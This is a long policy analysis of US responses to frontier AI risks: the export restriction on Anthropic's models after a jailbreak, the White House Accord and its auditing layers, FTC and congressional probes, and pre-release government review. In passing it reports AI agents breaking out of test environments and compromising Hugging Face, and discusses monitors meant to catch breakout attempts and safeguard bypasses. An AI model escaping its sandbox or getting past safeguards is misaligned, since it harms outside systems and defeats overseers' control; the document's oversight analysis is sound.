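The strongest case is for controlling a model's weights, because they are the technology itself and anyone who copies them can run the model. But Anthropic's users never get the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

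A model's answers are a more promising basis for a control on users. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack program for a Chinese intelligence officer, the answer might count as controlled technology, and sending it to Beijing would be an export in the ordinary sense. The regulations already cover some technology for building hacking tools, although they exempt work on disclosing software flaws for repair.

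But Lutnick's letter did not make that argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To defend the letter on this basis, Commerce would have to argue that it needed to stop all foreign use because Anthropic's classifiers could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal question would then become a factual one about whether the classifiers were reliable enough, on which the two sides disagreed.

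The broadest claim is that any use of the model is a "release" of its technology. The best argument for this rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, copied its models' abilities this way. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of a model, selling access transfers some of the technology, even though the weights stay in the United States.

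But under the regulations, showing object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. Object code is the form in which companies usually sell software. A computer can run it but people cannot easily read it, though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if this laborious way of extracting technology does not turn object code into a controlled release, distillation should not do so for a hosted model. The bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

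Commerce's past advice supports the same conclusion. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, and critics of the letter took this as a sign that the bureau lacked the power. The bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since only one chamber has passed it. The bureau's opinions are much stronger evidence because companies had relied on them for years.

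The letter's scope is also hard to justify. Section 744.22 concerns the intelligence services of particular countries, so it is not obvious why a Canadian accountant needed a licence. The government could answer that spies rarely give their real nationality, so a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would be easy to evade. It could add that section 4817 is not limited to particular countries. But that section also calls for officials to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process with public notice, and there is no sign that Commerce did this for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

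Before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view looks more accurate now that the text is known. The argument from dangerous answers could have supported a narrower order, but Lutnick's broad order depends on treating all use as a release.

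### Whether Commerce had a better route

Commerce could have listed the models openly instead. Every controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number, and in January 2025 a Biden administration rule created one for the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also treats the number as existing but unenforced. Whether the rule was rescinded or just unenforced, Commerce would have had to revive a policy that it had said would stifle American innovation.

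Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category, 0Y521, which the bureau uses for items it has not yet classified permanently. Commerce used it in January 2020 for software that helps train neural networks to analyse satellite images, so it has an AI precedent. A 0Y521 entry would have had to describe the technical features that made a model dangerous. Other developers could then have checked whether their models were covered, and Commerce would have had to explain why Fable 5 was on the list and GPT-5.5, a comparable OpenAI model, was not.

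Listing the models would have been fairer and more open, but it would not have solved the main legal problem. If using a hosted model does not release its technology, giving the model a classification number does not change that. Only Congress or a new regulation defining remote use as an export could close the gap, and the regulation might be challenged if it went beyond the Act.

Sanctions law covers some services that export law does not. The Treasury already restricts certain cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But according to the Harvard Law Review, that Act is an even weaker basis than the export rules, partly because it exempts informational materials.

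### How dangerous the jailbreak was

According to Dawn, Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He did not give evidence for this concern. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

The government's strongest argument rests on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 being the same underlying model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and an outside team got past some of those safeguards within days of the launch. Anthropic also said on 12 June that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An official with a few hours to decide could reasonably have worried about what else was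 possible, even if Amazon's example was minor.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work. It later reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

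Many security specialists agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter to the administration, with more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that the restriction had taken the best models away from defenders while attackers could get similar help elsewhere, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn such code into a fully automated attack. He added that Fable 5 could not take the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and find every security flaw in it, and that Amazon did not claim it could. If he is right, the jailbreak did not give users the ability the government feared most.

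Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, said she had seen Amazon's findings and that they involved defensive work. Axios also reported that Anthropic had brought in a well-known specialist to assess Amazon's concerns, and that this specialist had helped the Defense Department set up its programme of rewards for finding flaws. Moussouris' career fits that description, so her assessment may not have been fully independent of Anthropic.

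The public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic, because nobody has publicly shown that it unlocked anything other models could not do. But the main comparison comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and most of the people who signed Stamos' letter had probably not read Amazon's report. An independent laboratory could settle the question quite easily by giving the same tasks to several models.

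Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the original safeguards before 12 June, the department's action is hard to explain, but CAISI may have tested them only afterwards. CAISI's results, Amazon's report, the government's risk assessment and the list of approved organisations do not appear to have been officially published by 4 December. The June letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it.

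### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they ask what evidence Commerce had of a military-intelligence risk and whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard. They also ask what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted and who in the administration would decide.

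No written reply appears to have become public. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered some of the same points at a House hearing in July. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI.

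Kessler also confirmed that no other agency had conducted a review, and said none was necessary because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That is a reasonable account of how such letters usually work, but the House members had asked about the separate process for identifying emerging technologies under section 4817, which his reported answer does not address.

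### Review by the courts

Anthropic negotiated rather than suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

Legion would have had difficulty winning in court. The Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the delivery company objected that Commerce could hold it liable for packages whose contents it did not know. The district court dismissed the case, and an appeals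 court agreed in 2022. Anthropic has a similar difficulty with its users, and FedEx's defeat suggests that a court would not strike down an export rule merely because a company cannot check everyone it serves.

The critics' reading of "release" might therefore lose even if it is the better one, because a judge would ask whether Commerce had clearly exceeded the Act's limits rather than simply choose the best interpretation. Legion's best evidence would have been the bureau's earlier opinions. Legion also had a free-speech argument, since some courts have treated computer code as protected speech, but no court has settled how far that protection extends to a model's answers.

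No judge decided these questions because Legion dropped its suit after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). If Legion had continued, the government could have argued that there was nothing left to decide. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an export-licence appeal for that reason after the State Department ended the challenged policy. Legion could have replied that Commerce might reimpose the controls, since courts sometimes hear a case when the government stops voluntarily and remains free to resume. But few customers will pay for a long lawsuit over a service that is working again.

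### Speed, precision and the way out

Less than five hours after the letter arrived, nobody could use either model through Anthropic. Probably no other existing federal power could have cut off access that quickly. If a released model were helping attackers shut down hospitals or power stations, this speed would be valuable, and arguments over the meaning of "release" could wait.

Lutnick's first letter was imprecise because it restricted people by nationality, while officials were worried about people misusing a model's hacking abilities. A Canadian hospital employee needed a licence, but an American criminal did not. Lutnick could have included the exemptions of 26 June in that letter, which would also have spared the foreign engineers working on the repair. He could also have limited it to Fable 5 until officials had evidence of a problem with Mythos 5. A narrower order would have reduced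 the harm to customers and defenders during the 18 days of restriction.

Export controls would be even less useful against a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, as in the Hugging Face breach. Commerce could require a licence before foreign employees saw the weights, and its legal position is strongest there, but American employees could keep running the model.

The letter also gave Anthropic no clear way to end the restriction. The restriction applied "until further notice", and the letter described how to apply for a licence but named no standard that the models had to meet. Anthropic restored access to its models through negotiation. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new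 models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a voluntary industry standard.

Most of those promises go well beyond fixing one jailbreak. They may improve safety, but the government obtained them from a company that could not sell its best product, and no law determined how much the government could ask for. Anthropic also had reason to settle quickly because it was preparing to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

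Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first of these. Such a scale could give officials a reason to treat a minor bypass differently from a universal one, but the companies writing it would benefit from low scores.

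In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners the same day, at the government's request. When a member of Congress asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that declines the voluntary review in Trump's June order therefore risks a licence requirement on its next model, whether or not that requirement would hold up in court.

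## Voluntary commitments, outside auditors and the Federal Trade Commission

Three months after lifting the controls on Anthropic's models, the Trump administration tried to change developers' behavior through a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Such an agreement needs no vote in Congress, and no court has to uphold it. But the government gets only what the companies are willing to promise, and it needs some other power to act if one of them breaks a promise.

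### The text of the Accord

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, did not sign. The Accord says that every company training and deploying frontier models should adopt its measures, but only these six companies promised to do so.

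The measures come in four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. The first is internal controls, under which each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems. This applies "during training and deployment", so it covers a model that has no customers, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The clause does not specify what a company must do when monitoring finds a problem, or when it must stop a training run.

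The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal. The Accord says companies will "empower" this team but does not list its powers. That omission could matter, because an OpenAI team noticed the agents' unauthorised behaviour in May and the testing continued.

Under the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating "as intended". This standard lets the company set the level of safety. A monitor designed to catch half of the agents' attempts to break out would be operating as intended if it caught half. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

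The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone operating or checking the controls and makes sure the company fixes any faults. The Accord does not define "independent". At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power and can replace directors who disagree with him.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

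The published clauses contain no penalty for a breach and name nobody to decide whether one has happened. They do not require a company to tell the government if it fails an audit. Trump called the Accord morally binding. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that its rules resembled what the companies were already doing. If so, signing the Accord required little change, and existing practice had not been enough to keep Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI models inside their test environments.

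### The December deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met representatives of the six companies and set dates for parts of the Accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called these dates "official deadlines", but they are no more legally binding than the Accord.

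| What the companies are to do | Date | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for internal technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for their controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

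The wording comes from the White House statement, as reported by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA and quoted at greater length in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A company that has no minimum standards on 1 February will have broken a commitment, but one whose board committee has not met by then can say that it tried. The weakest wording therefore applies to the committee, whose members are the only people in the Accord who outrank the chief executive. Some coverage omitted this distinction. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a summary of Semafor's report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, described the committee as a firm promise.

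The dates are also in an odd order, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards. By the end of December it needs only a plan for its technical controls, so the auditor may have little to test at first. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would later be checking its own work.

IT之家 also reported that the parties had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. The December statement gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples but does not mention chemical threats, which the Accord includes.

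None of the deadlines had arrived by 4 December. The roadmaps should be the first real evidence of compliance, because they are the only item the companies agreed to announce. A company could hire an auditor on time without naming the auditor.

### What makes an audit informative

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in which some factories instead got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that a second team might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories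 then cut their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing how the auditors were paid. Smoke is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI laboratory. But an auditor of an AI developer has the same reason to be lenient, since a developer that dislikes the result can hire a different one next year.

The METR and Redwood reviewers of the Hugging Face breach were unpaid, but OpenAI still limited what they could examine. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that they did not determine when the company learned what its agents were doing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said they also could not question the main model involved. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called them "hand-picked investigators" in a letter quoted in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress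 isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). That description is a bit harsh, since the reviewers published findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

To answer Hawley's question, an auditor would need the company's logs and internal messages from before the incident, and private interviews with staff. To judge the risk of another breach, the auditor would also need to test models that the company does not plan to release.

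The standard has to be specific enough for a company to fail it. An auditor can check whether any agent reached the internet from a closed test environment in the past three months, but would find it much harder to judge whether controls are "robust", the word the Accord uses.

Publishing the full audit report could help attackers by revealing weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. The developer could still publish the auditor's name and fee, what the auditor examined, any requests for access that the developer refused, and the overall conclusion. Without at least these details, customers and officials would learn only that an audit had taken place.

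Financial auditing offers a stricter model. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the board's audit committee in charge of hiring a listed company's auditor. The Act also stops auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and a public oversight board inspects the auditors. The Accord has a board committee but does not say that the committee chooses the auditor, and nobody inspects the auditor's work. The FRONTIER Act would make some audits compulsory.

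### Embedded evaluators

Two of the signatories had already promised to let in outside evaluators, which could reveal more. On 12 September Amodei called in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for such evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

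An embedded evaluator has the advantage of being present before an incident. The METR and Redwood reviewers arrived only after the attack, but someone who had been working at OpenAI since the spring might have heard about the message board in time to ask why testing was continuing. An Accord auditor might never be on site on an ordinary working day, since the Accord does not specify how often the auditor must visit or how long an assessment should last.

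However, an evaluator who spends months beside a developer's staff may come to share their view of which risks are acceptable. The company can also end the arrangement. Both problems would be smaller if the evaluator had a fixed term and the right to publish its findings, or to warn the government, without the company's permission.

As of 4 December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published any findings from an embedded evaluator. One organisation could in principle serve as both embedded evaluator and auditor, so the two companies' choice of auditors this month may show how seriously they take the September pledges.

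### How a public promise becomes enforceable

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

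Section 5 does not generally require a developer to hire a safety auditor. But the FTC can sue a developer that falsely tells customers an independent auditor has checked its models. Arnold & Porter warn that signatories who depart from the Accord could face such actions from regulators and private parties. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act if a public company broke its promise in a way that amounted to a material misstatement to investors.

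The December deadlines make a case easier to bring, because whether a company has hired an auditor is a matter of fact. A claim about "robust" controls is closer to opinion, and deception is harder to prove if a company said only that it would aim to do something. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Zuckerberg's post saying the Accord should "give people more confidence" in the technology, reproduced in The Western Journal, may help with that.

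An FTC case usually begins with a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can also order companies to file reports for a study of an industry, even when it suspects nobody of breaking the law.

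Most cases that go further end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts specific duties, often for 20 years. The company usually does not admit wrongdoing. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order. A developer that misled the public about its audits would therefore probably receive an order first and face large fines only if it broke that order.

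In 2012 Facebook accepted a Federal Trade Commission order that required outside assessments of its privacy programme, and it hired the accounting firm PwC to carry them out. In 2017 PwC reported that the privacy controls were working effectively, though its report covered the period in which Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained millions of users' data.

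In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, and the FTC imposed a new one. The new order required an independent privacy committee on the board and let the agency approve and remove the outside assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on what managers said. These terms are close to a binding version of the Accord's last two layers, but they came seven years after the first order and followed a scandal.

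Consent orders also depend on the administration in office. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, after Trump's AI policy plan called for a review of orders that might burden AI innovation.

### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products. Walker reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

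The FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the investigation, that each ran to more than 50 pages. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case, in which staff would compare the companies' statements to customers with their internal records. The source also said the FTC would later send demands to outside AI organisations and planned to make senior executives testify.

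The demands can cover records on models that the companies never released, which makes them useful in a case like the Hugging Face breach. Connecting that breach to consumers would be harder, since the direct victim was another company. The FTC could argue that OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards misled the people who use ChatGPT, or that Hugging Face's own users suffered an injury they could not avoid.

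Andrew Ferguson is both FTC chairman and a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, which gives him a lot of leverage because a company that resists him in one role has to deal with him in the other. But finding that a signatory's safety claims were false would also discredit an agreement that his own task force is carrying out. He has accused AI companies of frightening the public to obtain a regulatory "moat" against smaller rivals.

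The investigation does not appear to have produced a complaint or settlement by 4 December, which is not surprising after seven weeks. An earlier FTC inquiry into OpenAI, which the Washington Post revealed in July 2023, does not appear to have led to a public case either.

### Congressional investigations

Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation of OpenAI on 9 September. In a letter, he sent Altman 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked why OpenAI had kept testing after it saw signs of "rogue AI activity". He also asked the company to disclose every incident in its history in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

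Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that an OpenAI spokesman replied to both inquiries by pointing to the company's investigation and published report. OpenAI does not appear to have published a fuller answer to Hawley by 4 December. House members had earlier asked the company to hand over its incident logs by 24 August, and Mother Jones reported that it provided only some of them, a week late.

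OpenAI could do this because a letter from a member of Congress is a request. If a private company ignores a subpoena from a Senate committee, however, the Senate can ask a federal court to order compliance, and defying the court risks punishment for contempt. The Senate Banking Committee showed how readily it can use this power on 3 December, when it approved a subpoena in a dispute over chip exports for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December. WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reported no audible dissent.

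*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats will control subpoenas in both chambers from 3 January 2027. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship, and his successor will decide whether to continue the investigation. A committee could force OpenAI to produce documents and Altman to testify, but it could not fine the company for the breach or order it to change its tests.

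### Self-policing and the record of earlier pledges

Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves and that the United States cannot let China take the lead. The best argument for his approach is speed. If the companies meet their first deadlines, each will have an outside auditor about three months after signing, while the FRONTIER Act has been before the House since July. Companies can also rewrite a test within days when a model behaves unexpectedly. They sometimes act against their commercial interests, as OpenAI did in September when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests.

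The argument that regulation would help China is weaker against compulsory outside audits than against a ban on new models. Hiring an auditor should not slow a developer down much, and all six companies have already agreed to do it, so a law from Congress requiring it seems unlikely to help China.

Mother Jones argued that Congress's failure to vote on most AI bills had left companies to police themselves on terms that many critics do not accept. A law would not necessarily end this self-policing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the magazine that even the state laws that pass mostly require companies to write and follow their own safety plans.

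Developers have kept some of their earlier promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and other matters, and more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Some companies may have had better security than they were willing to describe, so the scores partly reflect how much each company chose to disclose.

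At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did so. xAI produced a draft on time but missed its own deadline for a final version by about three months.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling future, much more capable AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

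Anthropic's best-known pledge dates from 2023, when it said it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had a serious argument, since a pause by one developer may let a less careful one take the lead. But the new exception applies in a close race, when a pledge to pause is most useful.

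The FTC would have had little basis for acting against Anthropic, because Section 5 prohibits misleading claims and a company that openly announces a weaker policy has not obviously misled anyone. The published clauses of the Accord do not stop a signatory from openly weakening its policy in the same way.

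## Government review before a model is released

The FTC can act on a false safety claim only after a company has made it. If the government tests a model before release, it may find a dangerous ability while the developer can still hold the model back. As of 4 December 2026, these tests were voluntary, at least on paper, and a House bill would make them compulsory. Any such scheme must specify which models it covers, who gets access, what the testers look for, how the developer learns the results, and who decides whether the model is released.

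### The order of 2 June

Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for its trade secrets. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early so that they can repair their own systems before attackers have it.

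The 30-day window comes before partners get the model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release usually follows the partner phase, so the public can wait more than 30 days. An earlier proposal had a 90-day window.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws. It would also exclude a model with modest hacking skills that tended to evade its developer's control. Officials could still test for those dangers, but only under separate agreements with the developers.

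The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as a source of power to license models, but they can still use any authority that agencies already have by law, which a later clause preserves. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees a stark contradiction between the disclaimer and the export restriction that Commerce placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later. The restriction went against the spirit of the order, but it probably did not breach the wording, because Commerce relied on export law. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer who felt forced into the "voluntary" process could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

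### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary process. Shortly before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was truly voluntary. On 4 August officials went through a draft at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other large companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it.

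An official soon said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. It apparently had not been published by 4 December.

Public information about the framework comes mostly from people who attended the briefings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that are "state-of-the-art" and present a "national-security risk". A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Officials from several parts of the administration jointly run the review. They hold the model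 in a high-security environment, log access in detail and, according to an Axios report that Nolan quotes, limit access by the developer's own employees.

Officials also told companies to submit models that were as close to launch-ready as possible. This helps reviewers assess the final product's safeguards, which they can learn little about from an early version. But by that stage the developer has spent most of the model's budget and may have announced a release date, so it will resist any finding that requires retraining. It may also have been using the model internally for months. Testing an early version for dangerous abilities and the finished version for the quality of its safeguards would address both problems, but would require two rounds of work.

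Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, quotes a report that a representative of Reflection AI, an American open-model company, argued for exemptions at a June meeting with officials. Those who wanted exemptions appear to have got them, but smaller developers are not sure they have benefited. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

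The exemption for open-weight models is odd from a safety point of view. A developer can withdraw a closed model or improve its safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall published weights. A check before release is therefore more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one of equal ability. But the open models that most worry US officials come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, Chinese companies that would be unlikely to give the NSA their models, so including open models would mostly have affected American developers.

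Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tests, and attackers might learn from the questions. But that does not explain why the administration also withholds the definition of a covered model, the timetable, and the names of the officials who decide. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the document published. Unlike its largest competitors, a start-up that has not read the rules cannot tell whether it will need to add a month to its launch plan.

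### GPT-5.6 and approval by request

The administration was influencing releases before the framework existed. On 24 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to give GPT-5.6, its next model, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity policy and the other for science and technology policy. Both advise the president and coordinate other agencies, but neither licenses products.

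OpenAI released the model to partners on 26 June and to the public on 9 July, so the preview lasted 13 days.

OpenAI could legally have refused. But Commerce had forced Anthropic's two best models offline 12 days before Altman spoke to his staff, and they were still offline. Nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, and after what happened to Anthropic, a threat would probably have been unnecessary. Fenwick also notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many of these developers. For a company in that position, waiting two weeks is much less risky than refusing a request that the government might enforce.

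A voluntary process can turn into informal approval when officials express a preference and the company knows that they can do it serious damage by other means. Without a published standard, the company cannot show that it has done enough, so the only safe course is to wait until officials say they are satisfied. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step by the administration created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank on the other side of politics, as saying that officials were "concocting" a "de facto licensing regime".

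They are probably right about the preview, since Altman described the government as approving customers. It is less clear that officials controlled the public release. Thirteen days is short, there is no public sign that OpenAI had to change the model, and the company may have wanted help choosing partners. A staggered release also makes good sense for security, even without coercion, because hospitals and banks can use the head start to find and fix flaws.

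The informality is a bigger problem than the delay, because in June OpenAI had the protections of neither a licensing law nor a truly voluntary scheme. Under a licensing law, the company would normally have had written reasons, a deadline and a way to appeal, and a customer left off the list could have asked why. Under a truly voluntary scheme, OpenAI could have refused without worrying about its next product.

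### What government testers have found

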